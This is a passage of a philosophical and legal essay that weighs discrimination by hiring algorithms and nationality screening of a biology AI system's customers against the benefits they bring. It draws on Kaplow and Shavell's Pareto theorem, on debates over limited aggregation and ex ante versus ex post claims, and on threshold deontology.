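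A small change to an algorithm's inputs can determine whether the law weighs the benefit of using it. If the hiring company replaces ethnicity with postcodes in its model, it may turn down nearly the same 200 people. Unless the postcodes correspond exactly to ethnicity, a British court would probably treat this as indirect discrimination, and the company could try to show that the model is a proportionate way to keep its warehouses staffed. American law makes a similar distinction. An employer can defend a neutral practice that disadvantages one race if the practice is necessary for the business, unless it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue.

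Costs can also affect the remedy a court orders. In *Manhart*, the Court ruled for the women regardless of the cost, but refused to order refunds of their past contributions. Fifty million Americans belonged to pension plans with reserves of more than $400 billion, and the majority feared that liability for past years could be devastating. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, pointing out that nobody had claimed the department's own fund was in danger.

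Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that European AI law uses the language of rights mainly to manage risks and balance interests. The balancing in the EU's AI Act partly supports this view. *Test-Achats* is evidence against it, because the judges used a right to strike down a rule that rested on accurate statistics about risk.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

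Against the moral objection, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999) that anyone who gives weight to a notion of fairness, other than one concerned solely with the distribution of income, must sometimes support a rule that makes everyone worse off. Their formal proof, published in 2001, covers any continuous method of ranking policies that is non-welfarist, which means it depends on something besides how well off each person is.

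The proof has four steps. In this example, a ranking adds up the welfare of 100 people and subtracts 5 points if employers use ethnicity in hiring.

1. **Find two situations with the same welfare and different scores.** Suppose everyone has a welfare of 10 in both, but employers use ethnicity only in the second. The fair situation scores 1,000 and the discriminatory one 995. A ranking that isn't welfarist must produce some pair like this.
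2. **Improve the lower-scoring situation for everyone.** Give each person a little more of something they all want, such as money, so that everyone's welfare rises from 10 to 10.01.
3. **Make the improvement small enough to keep the order the same.** The discriminatory situation now scores 996, which is still below 1,000. If a ranking is continuous, so that tiny changes never cause sudden jumps, a small enough improvement always exists.
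4. **Compare the two situations again.** The ranking still prefers the fair one, although all 100 people are better off in the other. This violates the Pareto principle.

It may seem odd that discrimination could leave everyone equally well off. It could happen if half of all employers favoured group A and the other half favoured group B, so that each person lost one job because of ethnicity and gained an equally good one. If this arrangement also made hiring slightly cheaper and everyone shared the saving, everyone would prefer it to fair hiring. (The lender whose stricter parity constraint left both groups with fewer loans is a more realistic case of a fairness rule that hurts everybody.)

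In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) conclude that officials should judge legal policies solely by their effects on well-being. They would count the humiliation of rejected applicants, because it lowers welfare, but give no further weight to the unfairness of rejecting them.

### Replies to the theorem

Law professor Howard Chang accepts the Pareto principle but denies that it requires giving up on fairness. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) defends a rule that starts from the fairest option and departs from it only if everyone prefers another. If the company's fairest option is to ignore ethnicity, the £3 million does not justify departing from it, because the 200 people the company would turn down object.

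The people harmed by the biased model could agree to it for enough money. Each loses £10,000 in wages and insult, so the company could pay each of them £12,000, or £2.4 million in total, and keep £600,000. Chang's rule would then allow the model, as long as nobody else preferred fair hiring. He treats fairness as a right that people can waive. American employment law is stricter, because workers can't waive their Title VII rights in advance.

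Chang's rule avoids the proof's conclusion by dropping continuity. If everyone prefers the discriminatory option, even by a penny, its ranking jumps from below the fair option to above it. Kaplow and Shavell objected that the smallest administrative saving could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone agrees to waive their right, which seems a reasonable condition. His rule also lets the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, because people may waive a right only when they can see what they would otherwise get. Kaplow and Shavell called that absurd, but people bargaining over a job offer also take their alternatives into account.

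Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept that the 2001 proof works for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. They object that welfarism, as social choice theorists define it, also requires every society to rank outcomes in the same way, which the Pareto principle alone doesn't require. For example, a country could give group B a welfare weight of 3 because employers excluded its members for generations. That reason would have nothing to do with anyone's present welfare, but the country's ranking would still favour every change that benefits everybody.

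Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, agree with this but consider it irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they criticise, such as the idea that a punishment should fit the crime, distinguish between outcomes within one society even when each person's welfare is the same in both. They seem to be right about discrimination. A weight of 3 would make the hiring model fail the cost-benefit test by £2 million, but fair hiring would still rank equally, for the country, with the arrangement in which half the employers favour one group and half favour the other. Someone who thinks the second is worse needs a principle to which the proof does apply.

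The economist Amartya Sen had questioned the Pareto principle itself decades earlier. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagined a prude, a lewd man and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread. Now suppose each of them has the right to decide what he himself reads:

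- Between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude decides, so nobody reading it is better.
- Between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man decides, so his reading it is better.
- Both of them prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better.

These rankings form a cycle, so for every outcome there is another that is better. Sen concluded that even a very modest right can conflict with the Pareto principle. He thought the principle less compelling when people agree only because of their wishes about each other's lives. In 1979, he added that welfarism ignores how people came to have their welfare. If a torturer gains as much as a poor person would from a redistributive tax, and his victim loses as much as a rich person would, a welfarist has to judge the torture and the tax alike.

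Sen's reply works best where unanimous agreement reflects meddling or resignation. For example, people in group B who have never known fair hiring might accept the biased arrangement for very little. Franklin notes that analysts already exclude preferences shaped by oppression, such as those of a contented slave. But a welfarist can exclude them too, and the theorem then applies to the remaining preferences. If well-informed people with no such history would all prefer the biased arrangement, insisting on fair hiring looks like valuing a principle more than the people it is supposed to protect.

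The hiring model is different because it leaves 200 people worse off. The Pareto principle does not rank two options when one person gains and another loses, so the theorem can't show that banning the model is a mistake. Kaplow and Shavell would say that a principle that gives bad results in a simple case deserves less trust in a complicated one. That is a fair reason for doubt, but many sensible principles give bad results in extreme cases, and few real policies make everybody better off.

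### Which arguments forbid measuring discrimination

The table separates an official measuring the harm the hiring model does from an official approving the model because its gains are larger.

| Position | Measuring the harm | Trading it for higher output |
|---|---|---|
| Rights as side constraints | Allowed | Forbidden, if there is a right against discrimination |
| Rights as trumps | Allowed | Forbidden, because output is an ordinary goal |
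| Equal standing has no price | Forbidden in money; counting victims is allowed | Forbidden on the basis of a price |
| Discrimination demeans or subordinates | Allowed, but a welfare figure is incomplete | Not settled by the theory alone |
| Discrimination is wrong because it harms | Allowed | Allowed if the weighted gains are larger |
| Law on direct race discrimination | Allowed, for example to set damages | Forbidden |
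| Law on indirect discrimination | Allowed | Sometimes allowed, if the practice is justified |
| Kaplow and Shavell's welfarism | Required | Allowed if total welfare rises |

Only the objection to pricing counts against measurement, and it applies to money more than to numbers in general. Anderson could accept a report that the model turned down 200 people who would otherwise have got jobs, but she would object to pricing the insult at £5,000. Reporting £5,000 in lost wages raises no such problem, since wages are already money.

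Most of the other arguments are about whether benefits can make discrimination permissible. A regulator who believes in side constraints can still use the £10,000 loss per person to decide which employer to investigate first, and a judge can use similar figures to set damages. But neither may weigh that loss against £3 million of output and declare the model acceptable.

An analyst who reports only the single figure of £2 million a year has already traded group B's losses against everyone else's gains. To leave open whether this trade is permissible, the analyst should report the £4 million gain and the £2 million loss separately, and state that the company caused the loss by using ethnicity.

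## Whether a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a right

Screening a biology AI system's customers by nationality is a hard case for anyone who believes in a right against discrimination. Suppose the system helps virologists design vaccines, but could also help someone design a virus that kills everyone. Refusing access to citizens of certain countries would lower by one in a million the chance that all eight billion people die. It would also shut out 20,000 harmless researchers, each of whom would suffer a loss worth $10,000, including the insult of being treated as a suspect. These numbers are invented, but American export rules already require companies to get a licence before sharing some sensitive technology with foreign nationals, even inside the United States.

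At $10 million per death, cost-benefit analysis clearly favours the screening:

Benefit: 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $80 billion

Harm: 20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million

The total benefit is 400 times the total harm, but it comes to only $10 per person protected, while each researcher loses $10,000. Someone can reject the screening without believing in a right against discrimination if they object to adding up small benefits across many people. Those who do believe in such a right have to decide whether a large enough benefit could override it.

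### Comparing claims one person at a time

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that the suffering of separate people doesn't add up to a larger suffering, because nobody experiences the total. If he could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin.

T. M. Scanlon took a less extreme position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his theory, called contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and each objection has to come from an individual. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks after an accident, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. When the individual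 harms are equal, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break the tie.

Frances Kamm argued in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that counting other people's sore throats against someone's life is disrespectful, because it fails to take seriously what that person stands to lose.

Comparing people strictly one by one also has unattractive results. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that it would favour saving one person from two broken legs over saving a million people from one broken leg each. Many philosophers therefore prefer limited aggregation, which allows harms to add up only when they are serious enough compared with the harm on the other side. Alex Voorhoeve's version, published in 2014, has four parts:

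1. Each person has a claim against being harmed, and a worse harm makes a stronger claim.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
4. We should satisfy the largest total of the claims that count, giving stronger claims more weight.

On this view, enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve bases the dividing line on how far people may favour themselves. A person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, so a lost leg counts against a death. Headaches don't count, because it would be wrong to refuse to put up with one to save a life.

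Under limited aggregation, the researchers' losses would not count if everyone were certain to die without the screening. But if a claim against a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth only $10, everyone else's claims may be too weak to count. Limited aggregation can't settle the case until we know how strong those claims are.

### Judging a claim before or after the event

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, on which we should judge each person's claim by how a choice changes their prospects before the outcome is known. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, illustrates this view with a choice between two vaccines for a million children, all of whom will die without one. Vaccine A fails in 1% of children, and nobody can predict which. Vaccine B always works against the disease but kills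 the 10,000 children who carry a known gene. Either way 10,000 children die, but vaccine A seems clearly better. Frick's view can explain this, because A leaves every child with a 1% risk of death while B makes death certain for some.

The ex post view judges claims by what happens to the people who turn out to be harmed. Its defenders usually give a claim less weight the less likely the harm is. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) shows why with the example of a new flight path over a small island. If an islander's possible death were given full weight, the tiny chance of a crash would outweigh the convenience of every passenger, ruling out air travel.

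Once the claims are reduced, it matters whether people's risks are linked. Suppose eight billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. About 8,000 will die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. If they all face one shared risk instead, the chance that nobody dies is 999,999 in a million. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases, but the table shows that the verdict on the screening can differ. The table assumes that a one-in-a-million chance of death is too small to count against a researcher's loss.

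| How we judge claims | Whose claims win if the risks are separate | Whose claims win if everyone shares one risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | The researchers' | The researchers' |
| After the event, reduced for improbability | Everyone else's | The researchers' |
| After the event, at full strength | Everyone else's | Everyone else's |

The top row shows the main weakness of Frick's view. With separate risks, it protects the researchers' access even though about 8,000 people will die as a result. Francis illustrates this with a lottery that will kill 800 of New York's eight million people. Each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, so judging claims before the event would lead us to save one Californian from certain death rather than save the 800 New Yorkers.

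Frick accepts that this would be wrong. He treats individual claims as only one part of morality, alongside reasons to make people better off, which can favour saving the 800. Francis replies that this brings back the original problem, because we would then need a rule for when small improvements in well-being may add up.

### Applying these views to catastrophic risk

Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, this would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

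Before the event, each citizen's risk of death falls by only one in two million, while each patient's falls from near certainty to almost nothing. Judging claims after the event doesn't help the citizens either. In every possible outcome, all 100 million of them die or none do, never just 50, so each citizen's claim has only one two-millionth of its full strength. If Arthur saves the patients, almost certainly nobody will die as a result. Curran concludes that Arthur must choose the patients if he funds either project, whether we compare claims strictly one by one or use limited aggregation.

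She argues that such tiny risks don't count against near-certain death, using the example of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. If he crosses to help, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross anyway, so by Voorhoeve's test his risk doesn't count against the child's life.

The test is less decisive for the screening, because the researchers would not lose their lives. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, so a one-in-a-million risk of death is about the same as the risk from ten trips. Refusing that risk would be mean if accepting it would spare a stranger a $10,000 loss and an insult, but it would not obviously be wrong. If people may refuse, their claims count, and the claims of eight billion people outweigh the researchers' claims by 400 to 1.

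Heikkinen directs a similar argument at strong longtermism, the view that in many decisions we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend this view, argue that moral constraints lose their force when enough is at stake. Heikkinen replies that it matters how much each person stands to lose. It is plausible that we may lie to save ten lives, because each of the ten has more to lose than the person lied to. It is much less plausible that we may let someone die to prevent an enormous number of broken nails, even if the total harm from the nails is larger.

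Heikkinen thinks this problem affects work on extinction even apart from the small probabilities. Much of the benefit longtermists see in preventing extinction goes to people who would otherwise never exist, and being brought into existence may be a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty.

Greaves and MacAskill object that people sometimes have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, even though one person's contribution makes only a tiny difference to anyone else. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can still matter when no much stronger claim competes with them. For example, you may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving somebody to die. This answer defends limited aggregation well. Heikkinen doubts that longtermists can adapt their view to limited aggregation and thinks they should argue against it instead.

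Curran notes that the same reasoning might rule out preparing for natural disasters, which could be evidence against limited aggregation, so she doesn't treat her result as a conclusive argument against longtermism. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both protect individuals from the sum of trivial harms and allow us to guard against unlikely catastrophes.

### Letting small risks of death add up

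Francis tries to do both. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers die, and 100 Texans are certain to die unless we help them instead. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation. Francis argues for it in three steps:

1. In the lottery that will kill exactly 800 New Yorkers, we should save them and not the Californian. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death must therefore count against certain death.
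2. Whether one person's claim counts can't depend on how many others have the same claim, or on whether we can satisfy them together. If it did, we would no longer be judging claims one person at a time.
3. The New Yorkers' claims therefore still count when their risks are linked, so that either all of them die or none do. Since 800 expected deaths are more than 100 certain ones, we should protect New York.

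Francis proposes a rule that gives this result. The worst harm a person might suffer determines whether her claim counts. The probability of that harm then determines how much her claim adds to the total and whether it is strong enough to exclude weaker claims. In the screening case, all eight billion claims count because each person might die, but none is strong enough to exclude the researchers' claims. The totals are $80 billion and $200 million, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

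Suppose we can either save one Californian, whom a lottery will select at random, or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. With enough Texans, Francis's rule implies that we should prevent the migraines, although it would imply that we should save the Californian if we knew who it was. The philosopher Joe Horton objects that any theory with this result is inadequate.

Francis replies that we already accept such trades. In-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If making them causes the same share of the 3.3 million yearly deaths from air pollution, it kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet few people think we must stop. We would probably feel differently if the victims were a few known individuals with a rare allergy to a chemical used in the factories.

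Curran and Francis disagree about step 2. Curran thinks linked risks are different because Arthur can't tell the ten patients that anyone will probably die if he saves them. That changes what he can say to them, but it seems odd that a New Yorker should have a weaker claim to protection because her neighbours would die on the same day as her. Curran's view would also give governments less reason to prepare for rare disasters than for common accidents that kill the same number of people on average.

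Francis also mentions, in a note, a simpler argument that governments can use. A policy of saving the larger expected number of people may be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will need help. This argument works well for a health budget, since almost anybody might become a patient. It works less well for the screening, because the researchers can tell from their passports that they will bear the burden.

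### Rights that give way above a threshold

Arthur has to choose whom to help, but the AI company itself would be discriminating against the researchers. A side constraint would forbid this whatever the benefit. Under threshold deontology, a more moderate view, ordinary benefits can't override a right, but high enough stakes can.

Many people reasoned like this during the Covid-19 pandemic. *So severe and close restraint* describes how governments restricted freedom of movement and association for long periods, which saved lives but also deprived people of income, schooling and company. Anyone who thinks these measures infringed rights but were justified accepts that a right can have a threshold.

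The law professors Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina want to make such judgements more precise. Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, economics, and morality*, propose adding mathematical threshold functions to cost-benefit analysis and apply the approach to areas including counter-terrorism and antidiscrimination law. A simple function of this kind permits an infringement only if

B − (K + m × H) > 0

B is the benefit, H is the harm to the people whose right is infringed, K is a fixed amount that any infringement has to overcome, and m is a multiplier that gives their harm extra weight. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the special case where K is 0 and m is 1.

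Suppose K is $1 billion and m is 100. The threshold for the screening is then

$1 billion + (100 × $200 million) = $21 billion

The $80 billion benefit is well above the threshold. If the screening lowered the risk by only one in ten million, the benefit would be $8 billion, too little to override the researchers' right. The break-even point is a risk reduction of about one in 3.8 million.

The result also depends on whether the company could lower the risk in other ways. If checking every customer's employer and research plans provided 90% of the protection, also screening by nationality would add only $8 billion of benefit. The nationality screen would then fail, though it would pass if the only alternative were doing nothing. Individual checks may also be more reliable, since an attacker from a banned country could recruit someone with a different passport.

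Anyone who uses a formula like this has to state how much protection a right deserves, but the formula doesn't provide a way to work out the correct amount. With m at 400, the threshold would be $81 billion and the screening would narrowly fail. Someone who wants a multiplier of 100 has no obvious way to persuade someone who wants 400.

B also depends on whether small claims can be added together, which is disputed. If eight billion claims worth $10 each are too small to count, B is zero and the screening fails at any positive threshold. If they do count, as Francis thinks, together they can override the right. A threshold deontologist therefore has to take a position on aggregation before using the formula.

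### Whether an unlikely catastrophe counts towards the threshold

The $80 billion is an average over two very different outcomes. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the screening saves eight billion lives, worth $80 quadrillion, which would pass almost any threshold. Otherwise, the company has discriminated against 20,000 people without saving anyone. The screening passes if the benefit counts in proportion to its probability, but fails if a benefit has to be reasonably likely before it can override a right.

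*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a problem for theories that use a probability cutoff. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but permissible to kill a deliberate attacker. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You don't know whether they mean to kill anyone, and each has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. If the rule permits shooting when the chance of innocence is below 10%, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%, so you may not shoot both.

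For catastrophic risk, the same problem can arise in reverse. Suppose a cutoff rejects many small safety programmes one at a time, although together they matter. It would also reject 20 companies' screens if the regulator assessed each one separately, but it might accept a single policy covering them all. The researchers' rights would then depend on how the regulator groups the decisions.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends cutoffs by assessing each choice separately, so that you may shoot both skiers if you may shoot each one. He accepts the strange consequence that if you could hit both skiers with one bullet, you may do so only if you could also have shot them one at a time.

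He also gives a reason for setting the cutoff at 50%. Suppose you can't remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, and you would rather go to a match. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are keeping a promise, going to the match when you made no promise, painting when you made no promise, and breaking a promise. If there is at least a 50% chance that you promised, then for each outcome in this ranking, painting is at least as likely as the match to turn out that well or better, and more likely for some, so going to the match would be irrational. Below 50%, this argument no longer rules out the match.

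The argument needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much worse one is than another, so it appeals to people who think wrongs can't be given a numerical value. But it also means the probability cutoff is the same for a white lie and for punishing an innocent person. Tarsney acknowledges that a 49% chance of punishing someone innocent seems far too high. He adds that if the rule depended on both the probability and the seriousness of a wrong, it would start to resemble expected value. A fixed cutoff has the same problem with catastrophes, because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight people the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion.

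Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, is more optimistic about combining rights with decision theory and argues that the theory's basic principles shouldn't put deontologists off. Someone could give discrimination a very large negative value and still multiply by probabilities. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. But ignoring small probabilities also has dangers. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds that one theory that ignores them, and treats some goods as better than any amount of lesser ones, ranks near-certain hell for any number of people above near-certain heaven.

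Weighing a catastrophe in proportion to its probability seems better for public policy, because small risks from many sources add up. But it makes rights vulnerable to fanaticism, because once the benefit includes trillions of future lives, no finite threshold will protect the researchers for long. It also gives the company a reason to exaggerate how much its screening reduces the risk. The screening is justified if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a million but not if it cuts it by one in ten million, and no test can distinguish the two. A regulator could respond by counting small probabilities in proportion only when the company has evidence for them, and by requiring it to show that individual checks would be much less effective.

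### Rights against being put at risk

The discussion so far has covered only the researchers' rights and everyone else's interest in safety. But people may also have a right not to be exposed to danger. Suppose Bill points a revolver with one loaded chamber at Joe, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun doesn't fire and Joe never finds out. Bill has done no physical harm, but many people would say he violated Joe's rights.

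Smith (not Jackson's co-author) identifies several signs that imposing a risk can infringe a right. No amount of pleasure for the person imposing the risk could justify it, the potential victim or a bystander may use force to prevent it, and the state may punish it even if no harm results.

A company that releases a dangerous AI model may be exposing eight billion people to a risk that most of them never agreed to, from a model most of them have never used. Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching superintelligence doesn't answer the objection that these people haven't consented, because it doesn't take consent into account.

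Almost everything we do puts others at some risk, so if every small risk violated a right, nobody could drive to a hospital without violating one. One reply is that people who face a small risk from other drivers also benefit from a society in which people can drive. Vaccination can likewise be in each child's interest even when it carries a small risk of death. It is harder to argue that an AI model benefits everyone it puts at risk when its profits go to a few shareholders, although people who never use it may still benefit from the vaccines it helps to design.

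The size of the risk matters too. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death, judged before the event, counts as a $10 loss to each person, far less than a researcher's $10,000 loss. A 1 in 1,000 risk equals the researcher's loss, and a 1% risk is ten times as large. If releasing the model created a 1% risk and the screening removed it, comparing people's claims one at a time, without adding them up, would favour the screening. Rights-based ethics therefore doesn't favour present harms by default. It can condemn a reckless AI release as strongly as a discriminatory loan refusal, because both make some people bear a burden they haven't accepted so that others can gain.

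The company's position is also weaker because the danger comes from its own product, which gives it options besides screening by nationality or risking extinction. It could respect both rights by removing the dangerous capability for everyone, or by giving access only to people who pass an individual check. Either option would reduce its sales and might slow useful research, but neither would single out the 20,000 researchers by nationality. A government trying to stop a danger it didn't create may not have these options.
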